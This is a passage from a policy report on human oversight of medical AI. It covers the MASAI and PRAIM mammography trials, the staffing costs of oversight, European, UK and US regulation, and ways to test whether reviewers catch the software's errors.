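Some of the best figures on reviewers' workload come from the MASAI trial. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report the cancers found and the readings needed. Women took part at four sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each mammogram to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

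The company had calibrated the software, Transpara, to give each score from 1 to 10 to about a tenth of examinations. In the trial, only 3,800 examinations (7.2 per cent) scored 10 and so needed a second reader. Another 368 had no score, mostly because of software failures, and also went to two readers. At that rate, a programme screening 1,000 women a week would need second readers for about seven unscored examinations even in a normal week.

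Radiologists could see the score in their worklist before they opened the images, but they could not see the software's marks until the end of the reading. According to Hernström and colleagues, the trial's designers wanted the score to influence readers. If readers know that cancer is rare among low-scoring images, they should raise fewer false alarms there, and they should miss fewer cancers among high-scoring images if they know it is more common there.

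The mammogram procedure suggested earlier instead hides the score until the radiologist has recorded her own view. The evidence for doing so comes largely from small experiments in which the software was often wrong. MASAI used visible scores in real screening and had good results overall, so a programme that hides them would replace a tested arrangement with a plausible but untested one.

The radiologists often overruled the software. It labelled 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled 38.9 per cent, rejecting about 400 of the flags. The figure doesn't show how many of those decisions were right. Fourteen of the sixteen radiologists had more than five years' experience in screening, so less experienced radiologists might have deferred more often.

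| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |

AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, with almost the same number of false alarms. When Gommers and colleagues also counted the interval cancers diagnosed later, they found that screening had caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it.

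The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, and the difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have helped these women, but some of the tumours might never have harmed them. Detecting such tumours is called overdiagnosis, and Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

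The 44 per cent reduction in workload refers to readings, not hours. The totals closely match those obtained by adding two readings for each consensus meeting, where two radiologists reassess a difficult case. They exclude time spent monitoring the software. The reduction also came from removing a human check. For more than nine in ten women in the AI group, only one radiologist read the images unless the radiologist referred the case to a consensus meeting.

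The reduction in reading workload varies between programmes. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a 33.5 per cent reduction in Denmark's, so a hospital shouldn't base its staffing on the Swedish figure without a local trial.

### Germany's PRAIM study kept both readers

In Germany, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, kept that rule. From July 2021 to February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites decided for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI. The researchers put an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. In 59 per cent of that group, only one reader used the AI. The other did not see its results, so the software could not influence that reading.

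| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Observational study |
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 |
| Human readers with AI | One for most examinations, two for the highest scores | Two for every examination |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with and without AI | 20.9 and 19.4 | 37.4 and 38.3 |
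| Workload | 44 per cent fewer readings | No comparison of reading time with and without AI |

The PRAIM rates are statistically adjusted for differences between the groups. But the radiologists chose when to use AI, so other differences may remain, which makes the comparison weaker evidence than MASAI's.

PRAIM also shows how people and software caught each other's misses. When a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to reconsider. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer, although the other reader might have found some of these cancers anyway.

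Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, close to the ratio in the hypothetical example of a radiologist who reviews everything the AI has cleared. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal. At that speed, reading all 154,891 such examinations in the AI group once would take nearly 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers, and reading them twice would double the time.

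Examinations without a normal tag took an average of 67 seconds. The difference of about 43 per cent doesn't mean that AI saved that much time, because examinations tagged as normal may be easier to read and the researchers could not measure reading times without AI. In a policy brief from Global Health Hub Germany, *Trustworthy AI in Health*, Colbert, Druga and colleagues present the figure as a comparison with standard reading, but acknowledge in a footnote that the study had no measurement for standard reading.

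The PRAIM researchers also modelled a service in which nobody reads the examinations that the software tags as normal, about 57 per cent of the total. They estimated that it would still find 16.7 per cent more cancers and recall 15 per cent fewer women than reading without AI. With no reviewer for those examinations, only a monitor working from later diagnoses could discover which cancers the software had missed.

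The monitor's independence would then matter even more. Colbert and colleagues report that the software, Vara, was certified as an independent second reader in October 2025. They also write that the company behind it evaluates the software in-house without an independent audit trail, and co-funded and co-authored the PRAIM study. The company has an interest in its product's success, though that doesn't make the results wrong. Screening programmes should therefore keep their own figures on missed cancers rather than depend entirely on the provider's.

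### What is left of the saving after oversight?

Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, told Lund University that there is "a rather low bar" to starting to use the software, since a hospital mainly has to integrate it into its existing IT systems. Overseeing it afterwards takes more work. *The EU AI Act*, the compliance guide for healthcare facilities, assigns the duties to IT, legal, clinical and ethics departments. It cites an EU study in which only 26 per cent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act, and concerns included cost and logistics.

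In the earlier example of a programme that screens 1,000 women a week, a reduction like MASAI's would remove 880 readings. At 50 seconds per reading, roughly the average in PRAIM's AI group, that would save about 12 hours a week. The oversight times below are invented.

| Oversight work | Assumption | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists record a first judgement | 5 extra seconds for each of 1,120 readings | 1.6 |
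| A radiologist rereads a random sample | 500 examinations a month, 50 seconds each | 1.6 |
| The clinical lead reviews performance | Half a day a week | 3.0 |
| An analyst prepares the figures | Two-thirds of a day a week | 4.0 |
| A radiologist reviews interval cancers | 80 a year, 30 minutes each | 0.8 |
| Total | | 11.0 |

On these assumptions, oversight takes up nearly all the time saved. The programme still gains some radiologists' time, because the analyst doesn't have to be a doctor. If the clinical lead is a radiologist, radiologists save 12 hours and spend 7 on oversight. Oversight would add less work in a programme that already reviews its interval cancers, and the saving would be larger if each reading took longer than 50 seconds.

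The programme's size also makes a large difference. A programme four times as big would save about 49 hours a week, and oversight would take about 18 hours if the sample, the clinical lead's review and the analyst's work stayed the same. Small programmes therefore have good reason to share a monitor. Because MASAI found more cancers, a programme might reasonably adopt the software even if it saved no time.

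### An illustrative calculation for outbreak signals

An outbreak desk needs a separate calculation because it works every day of the week. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software raises 200 signals a day. A duty officer needs 3 minutes to screen each one, and 10 per cent of signals need another 30 minutes of verification.

Screening: 200 × 3 minutes = 10 hours a day

Verification: 20 × 30 minutes = 10 hours a day

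The desk has 20 hours of work a day, or 7,300 hours a year. An employee who works 220 shifts a year, with 6 productive hours in each, provides 1,320 hours. The institute therefore needs 7,300 ÷ 1,320, or about 5.5 full-time posts. The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | Hours of work a day | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 signals, 10 per cent need verification | 20 | 5.5 |
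| 400 signals, 10 per cent need verification | 40 | 11.1 |
| 400 signals, but none of the extra ones need verification | 30 | 8.3 |
| 200 signals, 20 per cent need verification | 30 | 8.3 |
| 200 signals, with only 1 minute to screen each | 13 | 3.7 |

If the number of alerts doubles and the institute hires nobody, the existing staff can spend 3 minutes on each of the 400 signals but will have no time to verify any of them. They will more likely screen faster, which is tempting because cutting each check to one minute appears to save almost two posts (last row). Alerts may also double during a large outbreak, when the institute needs the same epidemiologists to investigate it.

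The 5.5 posts cover the average amount of work but don't guarantee that somebody is always available. Keeping one person on duty day and night, in three shifts, takes about five posts and provides 18 productive hours a day, two fewer than the work requires. Keeping two people on duty at all times, so that each can immediately check the other's important dismissals, takes about ten. An institute might instead have two officers during the day and one at night with a colleague on call. A team with just enough staff for an average day will fall behind on a busy one and may miss its two-hour limit for severe diseases.

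These posts cover only the reviewers. Sampling 1 per cent of articles from the Robert Koch Institute's wider selection of sources, as in the earlier example, would add about 25 items a day, or another third of a post at 3 minutes each. A monitor who works one day a week adds a fifth of a post, bringing the total to about six, excluding the on-call manager and the board.

Whether the software saves time depends on what the institute did before. The Robert Koch Institute's usual 56 sources produced about 81 articles a day, which would take about 4 hours to screen at 3 minutes each. Screening 200 AI signals takes 10 hours, so an institute that switched from such a list would have more than twice as much screening to do. The Robert Koch Institute's wider selection of over 1,000 sources produced about 2,540 articles a day, which would take 127 hours to read. The 117 hours a day that a vendor could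 claim to save would be a real saving only for an institute that had been reading all of them. An institute that had screened only the shorter list would gain wider coverage, but would need more staff to use it.

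## What have health regulators and national authorities specified?

National authorities organise, pay for or inspect health services, so they could answer many of the staffing questions that the AI Act leaves to hospitals. However, many countries had no agency to do this work when WHO last asked.

### Who monitors AI in European health care?

*Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* (Adib, Letchford and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey conducted between June 2024 and March 2025, to which 50 of the region's 53 member states replied. The region extends well beyond the EU, to Türkiye, Israel and central Asia. Twelve states (24 per cent) reported that a government agency was monitoring AI in health care, and another 13 were developing one. The other 25 reported neither.

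| What the state had | States, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| An agency that monitors AI in health care | 12 |
| Legislation on the governance and oversight of AI in health | 4 |
| Ethics guidelines specifically for AI in health | 4 |
| Liability standards for AI, or guidance on applying existing ones | 4 |
| A policy on how people can complain about AI | 5 |
| A health data hub | 33 |

Another 18 states were preparing legislation on oversight. But 32 had no policies on AI in the health sector, or their representatives were unsure whether they had any.

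Even the 12 agencies may not check how well people oversee AI. Each country could interpret the survey's terms for itself, and at one point Adib and colleagues describe the same question as one about monitoring AI adoption. An agency that counts how many hospitals have bought mammography software might therefore qualify, even if it doesn't track the cancers that the software and its readers miss.

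Data hubs, which pool health records for analysis, are much more common than monitoring agencies. Of the 33 states with a hub, 32 collect data on hospital inpatients. The main way to find cases an AI system missed is to match its outputs with later diagnoses, so many countries already hold part of what they need. They would still have to add the AI's outputs to the hub and assign someone to compare them with the diagnoses.

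### The AI Act in the four largest EU economies

The survey closed before Italy passed its national AI law. *Harnessing AI for Health and Economic Competitiveness* (Leal, Kohan and Yap, 2026) describes the later situation in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. It was written for HealthAI, a Geneva organisation that works on the regulation of AI in health, and draws on documents published by April 2026 and 20 consultations with officials, companies, academics and civil society. Roche and Philips, which both sell medical technology, funded the work, but HealthAI says it kept full editorial independence.

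| Country | Arrangements by April 2026 | Main strength, according to HealthAI |
|---|---|---|
| France | Existing health and data-protection regulators; no formal AI supervisory authority yet | Mature institutions and data governance |
| Germany | A draft law giving the Federal Network Agency a coordinating role; parliament had not approved it | Ways to pay for digital health products |
| Italy | A comprehensive national AI law; powers to impose penalties expected by October 2026 | National legislation |
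| Spain | The EU's first AI supervisory agency | Europe's first AI sandbox, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision |

Each country will have two kinds of supervisor for medical AI, one for AI and one for medical devices. Leal and colleagues found that no country had yet shown in practice that the way it divides work between them is effective. They recommend joint mock exercises before the duties for high-risk AI begin to apply.

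Such an exercise might start with a hospital that reports a cluster of cancers missed by both its mammography software and its radiologists. The device regulator would examine the software. The AI authority would need to check whether the hospital had assigned competent overseers and given them enough support, as Article 26 of the AI Act will require. If each authority assumed the other was examining the radiologists' workload, it could go unexamined.

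Notified bodies will not fill that gap, because they assess the product, not the hospital's staff rota. They are also short of capacity. Fifty-one could certify medical devices in October 2025, but they need more expertise in AI and data science to assess products under the AI Act.

Funding is another obstacle. Leal and colleagues report that only Germany and, to a lesser extent, France have structured ways for the health system to pay for AI tools. Spain and Italy can approve a tool without giving hospitals a budget to use it. A payment scheme could also help with oversight if it covered both the licence and the hours that the analyst and the radiologist spend checking the software's performance. Otherwise, a hospital would have to fund those hours from another budget.

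HealthAI's main complaint was that legal duties were arriving before the standards and institutions needed to meet them. The July 2026 delay has since given countries more time, but they still have to set up and test their arrangements.

### France: a promising panel and a modest law

French policy uses the term *garantie humaine*, or "human guarantee", for human oversight of medical AI. People supervise an algorithm at set points before and after it goes into use. WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health includes the same idea under the name "human warranty". French supporters of the idea propose panels of health professionals and patient representatives that regularly re-examine a sample of the cases the software has handled.

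France's bioethics law of August 2021 is binding but requires much less. Article 17 covers medical devices whose algorithms have learned from large amounts of data. A professional who uses one for prevention, diagnosis or treatment must make sure the patient knows about it and about any resulting interpretation. Professionals must have access to the patient's data and the device's results, and the device's designers must make sure users can understand how it works. The law leaves the health minister to specify the devices and how professionals should use them, after consulting the health authority (HAS) and the data-protection authority (CNIL).

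A woman attending breast screening would therefore learn that software had helped read her mammogram, but Article 17 does not require the programme to set up a review panel, record overrides or measure how many errors its radiologists catch. HAS also published a short guide to generative AI in October 2025, which advises health workers to verify what the AI produces. This is sensible advice for a doctor checking an AI-written letter, but employers still have to decide how much time doctors get for this.

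Germain, Gruson and colleagues (2025), in *Applying artificial intelligence to rare diseases*, call the human guarantee a key issue for innovation in medicine. David Gruson works at Ethik-IA, a French group that promotes the human guarantee. The article is a literature review and did not test whether review panels reduce harm.

It does describe a use of AI that such a panel would need to approach carefully. Software searches hospital records for patients who may have an undiagnosed rare disease, and specialists examine the files of the patients with the highest scores and decide whether to order more tests. A panel that re-examined only those files could find false alarms but would miss any patient the software had wrongly scored low.

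Sampling low-scoring cases as well would help, but a small panel would rarely see a missed cancer. If one in 1,570 cleared mammograms hid a cancer, the invented rate used earlier, a panel that reread 30 cleared mammograms every three months would have about a 7 per cent chance of seeing a missed cancer in a year. The panel would be better at finding frequent problems, such as explanations that radiologists misunderstand, and patient representatives might notice a confusing letter that doctors no longer read.

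### Guidance in Spain and Ireland

The human oversight guideline from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, is non-binding and covers every sector. It grew out of the country's sandbox and is meant to help organisations meet the AI Act's requirements. According to Leal and colleagues, guidance and sandboxes in all four countries accompany formal enforcement rather than replace it. A Spanish hospital could use the guideline to plan its oversight, but it would need to work out the details for each service, such as how many mammograms one radiologist can review in a shift.

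In Ireland, the Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA) is responsible for guidance on AI in health and social care. It also sets standards for services and inspects many of them. HIQA deals with the organisations that use AI, whereas much of the European work on standards is for those that make it. HIQA is therefore well placed to ask a hospital who reviews the AI's outputs and what happens when that person is away.

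### England's clinical safety officers

England already requires a named person to take responsibility for the safety of health IT. NHS England's standard DCB0160 requires an organisation that introduces a health IT system to appoint a clinical safety officer, and a companion standard, DCB0129, requires the same of the manufacturer. Both standards are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012.

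The officer must be a clinician with current professional registration and training in managing clinical risk. The organisation keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could harm patients and what the organisation has done about each one, and writes a safety case explaining why it considers the system safe enough to use. It must update both as the system changes or new risks emerge.

For mammography software, the hazard log might include a cancer given a low score, a failed upload and an update that changes the number of flagged examinations. Each hazard would need a control, such as sending unscored examinations to two radiologists. This is more specific than Article 26 of the AI Act, which does not name a profession or require a hazard log.

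The officer's work mostly concerns the system as a whole, so a hospital still needs radiologists to judge individual images. The standard sets no minimum hours for the officer and no limit on the radiologists' workload. The officer also depends on other people's reports. If nobody matches screening records with later cancer diagnoses, she could keep a careful hazard log and still not know that the software had begun to miss more cancers.

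### What the UK's National Commission recommended

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up an independent commission on AI in September 2025. The commission's report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), appeared on 10 September 2026 with 44 recommendations. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The commission had only an advisory role, and Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) confirms that the government's response does not immediately change the law.

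The recommendations on responsibility after deployment matter most for oversight. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a model in which manufacturers, healthcare organisations, professionals and regulators each have their own duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital should set out the risk controls each will provide. The Commission does not want frontline staff to be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without enough support.

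A contract for mammography software could, for example, require the manufacturer to announce each update a month ahead and report performance every quarter. The hospital could agree to send the manufacturer details of later cancer diagnoses. But a small hospital may have little bargaining power with a large company, and a contract could also make the hospital responsible for errors it cannot detect. The Commission's recommendation would work better if the government supplied standard terms.

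Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* also recommends that health departments define what it means for an organisation to be ready for AI, and that employers make sure staff are equipped to use it. HTN reports that the government would create a "toolbox" to help hospitals assess their readiness, put risk controls in place and set up governance. Hospitals would share their methods and gain access to a collection of other organisations' practices, so clinics using the same software could compare how well they check it.

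Unclear liability is one reason for these proposals. The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that between 77 and 88 per cent of each group of respondents thought the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, by the technology trade association techUK, describes a "climate of fear" among developers and deployers. Respondents probably have stronger views than average, but the agreement across patients, clinicians and companies is still notable.

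### Monitoring and staged approval

The Commission also wants monitoring to continue throughout a device's working life. HTN lists more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. techUK says the monitoring proposals include escalation when performance deteriorates. A programme would still need a figure for how far performance must fall before anyone acts.

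Doctors can already report faults in AI devices through the Yellow Card scheme, which covers problems with medicines and devices. Mondaq reports that many clinicians don't know this. Better publicity would help, but only with errors that a doctor notices, such as a mark on the wrong breast.

New AI models could also enter the NHS in stages. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to driving with L-plates. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and it would gain fuller authorisation only after performing safely. Patients could benefit earlier, and regulators would see how the model worked in a real clinic before allowing wider use.

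HTN adds that the first users could be healthcare organisations that have shown they are ready for AI. They would be safer places to start, but they are also likely to have more staff to monitor the model than other hospitals. A model that worked well there might perform worse in a hospital where one radiologist reads the images, monitors the model and trains the staff. Regulators would therefore need to know how much supervision contributed to a model's good results before it moves to the next stage.

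Another recommendation concerns predetermined change control plans, which set out in advance what changes a manufacturer may make to its software and within what limits. Mondaq notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses such plans, and Burges Salmon reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance on them by December 2026. A plan would make updates easier to oversee if the hospital also received a copy and knew when the manufacturer had used it. Otherwise, an approved change could still surprise the radiologists who use the software.

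### What the UK government has promised, and when

Burges Salmon sets out ten priorities for the next year. One is to strengthen accountability through a working group that will clarify who is responsible for what. The group will include the health department, the MHRA, professional regulators, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects services in England, and NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims. The MHRA has promised a detailed plan with roles and deadlines by spring 2027, followed by annual progress reports. It also intends to consult by spring 2027 on new rules for classifying software.

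Guidance on usability and human factors should progress during 2027. It could affect oversight directly, because screen layout can determine whether a radiologist sees the software's output before forming her own opinion. The MHRA is also considering how manufacturers should document the general-purpose AI models inside their products, which might help a hospital find out when an outside company has changed a model.

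Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) explains that a health bill would let the MHRA license devices directly, instead of relying on outside bodies to assess them as it does now. The bill leaves the details to later regulations. A licence could include conditions on how hospitals use a product, but nothing yet indicates that it would set a staffing level.

The recommendations rest mainly on evidence of what people want. The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people, and MHRA reports broad support for AI with strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about its use. The Health Foundation, an independent charity, held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Accuracy was their highest priority, and they considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI. These findings are a good reason to keep people involved,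 but they cannot show which oversight arrangement catches the most errors.

Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, said in the same announcement that the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at scale. The next phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA's sandbox for medical AI, may provide some evidence. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that this phase will focus on how to monitor devices in use and manage them safely. If participants measured how often staff caught the software's errors, the phase could produce some of the figures that hospitals now lack.

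### When human review keeps software unregulated

Some British rules already treat review by a clinician as a reason not to regulate a product as a medical device. For example, the MHRA has issued guidance on ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and writes notes. HTN reports that, under this guidance, products intended solely to transcribe, summarise or draft letters for a clinician to review can fall outside the device rules. The MHRA advises users of these products to consider what practices they need to deploy them safely.

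That relies heavily on a review whose quality nobody is required to measure. As with AI-written discharge summaries, someone who checks only the text can miss a serious omission. A hospital using such a tool would need to make sure doctors had time to compare the notes with what the patient said.

American law uses a similar idea. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, with the intent that she does not rely primarily on the software when making a decision about an individual patient. The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision-support software explains how the agency currently interprets these conditions but, unlike the Act, is not binding.

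The rule is mainly for developers, who have to decide whether their product is a medical device. A program that recommends a drug could be exempt if it showed the doctor the patient data and medical guidelines behind its suggestion. Mammogram-reading software cannot be exempt, even if it shows the basis for its results, because another condition excludes software that analyses medical images.

The European Commission's draft guidelines take the opposite approach, since under them adding a human decision-maker does not change a system's category. The American rule gives developers a reason to make their software's reasoning visible, which could help doctors to question it. But doctors who can check a recommendation may not do so. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, doctors could have reasoned through each case themselves, but wrong advice still misled them. The American condition does not require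 hospitals to give doctors time for the review or to record how often they disagree with the software.

### How the measures compare

The table applies the eight operating questions that EU law leaves wholly or partly open. The UK government has accepted the Commission's recommendations but has not yet worked out many of the details, so its position in late 2026 is "to be decided".

| Operating question | France, 2021 bioethics law | England, safety standard DCB0160 | UK, National Commission's plans | US, decision-support exemption |
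|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the system? | No named overseer; the professional using it has duties to the patient | A clinical safety officer | Shared duties; a working group will clarify them | The clinician who receives the recommendation |
| How many people? | No rule | At least one officer | To be decided | No rule |
| How much time per case? | No rule | No rule | To be decided | No fixed time |
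| Which cases do they review? | No rule | No rule; the officer works from a list of hazards | Continuous monitoring; sampling to be decided | The clinician must be able to review every recommendation |
| What triggers a stop? | No rule | The organisation judges whether the risk is acceptable | Escalation if performance declines; threshold to be decided | No rule |
| What replaces the system? | No rule | No general rule, though a fallback can be a risk control | To be decided | No rule |
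| What do people record? | No duty to record overrides | Hazard log and safety case | More regular performance reports | No duty to record overrides |
| What catch rate is sufficient? | No rule | No rule | To be decided | No rule |

England's existing standard specifies most clearly who is responsible and what the organisation must document. The French panel is the most developed proposal for reviewing past cases, but the 2021 law does not require it. A hospital could combine the two by having its safety officer convene a panel and add the errors the panel finds to the hazard log.

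### Surveillance and planning

Very little of this applies to systems that monitor outbreaks or help officials plan services. Outbreak tools are usually not medical devices and usually do not involve individual patients. The French law covers medical devices that professionals use for a patient's prevention, diagnosis or care. The American exemption concerns recommendations about individual patients, and the British proposals for monitoring and staged approval concern medical devices.

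This focus on clinical care can make the rules seem broader than they are. Leal and colleagues write that most healthcare AI falls into the AI Act's high-risk category, which may be true of software for diagnosis and treatment. Outbreak detection and most epidemic forecasting are probably outside it. A country could therefore have an AI authority, a medical-device regulator and a health-data hub, and still have no one responsible for asking why an outbreak tool had raised no alert.

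A public-health institute could still adopt the hazard log, review panel and contract terms used in clinical care, but for now it would have to do so on its own initiative and fund the work from its own budget.

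## How can anyone check that oversight works?

Even a hospital with a safety officer, a hazard log and a review panel has to test its radiologists and its software together to find out how many of the software's errors the radiologists catch.

### From checklists to experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of possible tests. The simplest is a checklist. An auditor confirms that the hospital has trained its overseers and told them about automation bias, and that the software has a stop button. But a hospital could satisfy every item while its radiologists missed most of the software's errors. The auditor could also keep adding items, such as skills, shift lengths and finer details, with no obvious place to stop.

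The most demanding test is an experiment. Researchers record whether overseers monitoring a system for a set period notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right cases. They can also compare two arrangements, such as two ways of explaining the software's output. Experiments give direct evidence, but they take people who know how to design and interpret them, and one question may need several studies. A result from one hospital may not hold in another, or in the same hospital after a software update or staff change. The paper does not specify how often to repeat the test.

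Experiments can also measure the wrong thing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A study might record how often radiologists accept an AI suggestion when the hospital wants to know how many women have cancers that go undetected.

A regulator could start with a checklist and ask for an experiment where the checklist answers are unclear. Some goals are hard to test with either method. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once, so testers may not agree on which outputs are wrong. Accuracy in breast screening is easier to test, because a biopsy or a later diagnosis often shows whether the software was right.

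### What logs can and cannot prove

The software already produces logs, but they may not contain enough information to replace a test. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) sets out what a record must contain to settle a factual question about a particular event. The record must identify the event in terms that matter to the question, for example that a message contained protected data and not merely that the system sent a message. It must also show the relevant connection between events, such as whether someone had authority when a decision took effect.

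In the earlier example, an outbreak warning goes to hospitals after ten minutes unless a duty officer cancels it. An ordinary log might record that the software created the warning at 3.00 and sent it at 3.10. To establish that the officer could have stopped it, the log would also need to record that she was on duty with permission to cancel, that the warning reached her screen and that the cancel button worked during those ten minutes. Protecting the log against tampering would not add any of these facts.

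Even the fuller record would prove only that she had the opportunity. She might not have read the warning, or might not have recognised the mistake, and a record can itself be false or incomplete. Janssen also limits the argument to yes-or-no findings about specific events, which excludes statistical measures such as a catch rate. To calculate a catch rate, the institute has to know which outputs were wrong, and that information usually comes from another source, such as a laboratory.

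Janssen made the argument about AI agents, which choose their own steps, and has not yet reported a test of it. The planned experiment would give three panels of experts records of the same events, with more detail for each successive panel, and compare how many questions each panel answers correctly.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate, the share of outputs that people change, is easy to calculate from a log. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5 of 100 cases. One overseer overrides only those 5, and another overrides 5 correct outputs instead. Both have an override rate of 5 per cent, but the first catches every error and the second catches none. The table adds two more overseers and assumes that overriding a correct output always produces a wrong result.

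| Overseer | Override rate | AI errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Wrong results at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only the 5 errors | 5% | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 5 correct outputs | 5% | 0 of 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Never overrides | 0% | 0 of 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Overrides 20 outputs, including every error | 20% | 5 of 5 | 15 | 15 |

The last overseer has a perfect catch rate, yet she leaves three times as many wrong results as the one who never overrides. Her approach makes sense only if an uncaught error does more than three times as much harm as a false override, which may well be true when the uncaught error is a missed cancer and the false override leads to an unnecessary medical test. A test of oversight therefore has to measure false overrides as well as the catch rate, and someone has to decide how to weigh the two.

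*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example in which language models acted as the overseers. When they were shown a detailed record of the steps behind each piece of work, the share of flawed items they missed fell from 1.4 per cent to zero, but the share of correct items they rejected rose from 39 to 60 per cent. Among 1,000 items, half of them flawed, they would catch 7 more flawed items and reject 105 more correct ones. People might respond differently, but a test that counted only missed flaws would have recorded this as an improvement.

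An override rate of zero can still be a useful warning. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software development, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing it. But the warning is weak where errors are rare. At the miss rate in the earlier invented example, a radiologist who reads 300 cleared mammograms has an 83 per cent chance of encountering no missed cancers.

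A hospital can learn more from the cases behind the override rate than from the rate alone. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining the reasons for corrections, the time spent on reviews, and individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of the cases in which the person agreed with the AI, because a careless approval leaves no override to investigate.

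### A test that inserts known errors

Airports already use a more direct method, which the EDPS describes: they insert fictional threats into X-ray images. The European Union (2023) regulates this in detail in its aviation-security rules. The software must not reveal that an image is a test until the screener has responded or missed the threat. It must then show her the result, and store each screener's results for at least 12 months. Employers must evaluate each screener every six months, give her the results and use them to plan her training.

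A breast-screening programme could adapt the method as follows.

1. Staff collect past examinations with known outcomes from another screening centre, so that no reader remembers them. They run the current software on these examinations and select cancers it misses, healthy tissue it wrongly marks and cases it gets right.
2. A test administrator adds the selected cases to the ordinary worklist at random times, under invented identities.
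3. The booking system blocks any letter or appointment for these identities. Radiologists still read every real examination in the usual way.
4. After the radiologist records her final decision, a message tells her that the case was a test and shows the correct answer.
5. The programme calculates the catch rate for each type of error, the share of correct outputs that readers override, and the time they take.
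6. It repeats the test after a software update or a change to the scanners or display. Staff first run the new version on the stored examinations, because it may make different errors.

Reading time matters because a radiologist might catch more errors in the test by working at a pace she could not sustain. It would also help to show some of the test cases without the software's output. A catch rate of 40 per cent with the software would suggest that it had misled readers if the same readers found about 70 per cent without it, but not if they found 40 per cent either way. Readers found about 70 per cent without the software in the NHS eye-tracking study, which AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* also reports.

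The test cases have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 test images. The screeners judged 34 per cent of them unrealistic in some way, for instance because a weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65 per cent of images of loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of images of bags. If screeners learn to recognise test images, their scores no longer measure how well they detect real weapons.

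A screening programme can keep test cases from looking pasted in by using whole examinations, but details such as an old image format or a lack of mammograms from earlier rounds could still reveal that a case is a test.

### How many errors to insert

If the programme expects its readers to catch about 70 per cent of the errors and wants to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points, it needs:

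1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 81 inserted errors

Here 1.96 is the value for 95 per cent confidence, 0.7 and 0.3 are the expected shares of errors caught and missed, and 0.1 is the margin of 10 points. The number rises quickly with more ambitious aims.

| Aim | Inserted errors needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a catch rate near 70% to within 10 points | 81 |
| Do the same separately for missed cancers and false marks | 162 |
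| Estimate a catch rate near 70% to within 5 points | 323 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% after an update | About 350 before the update and 350 after it |

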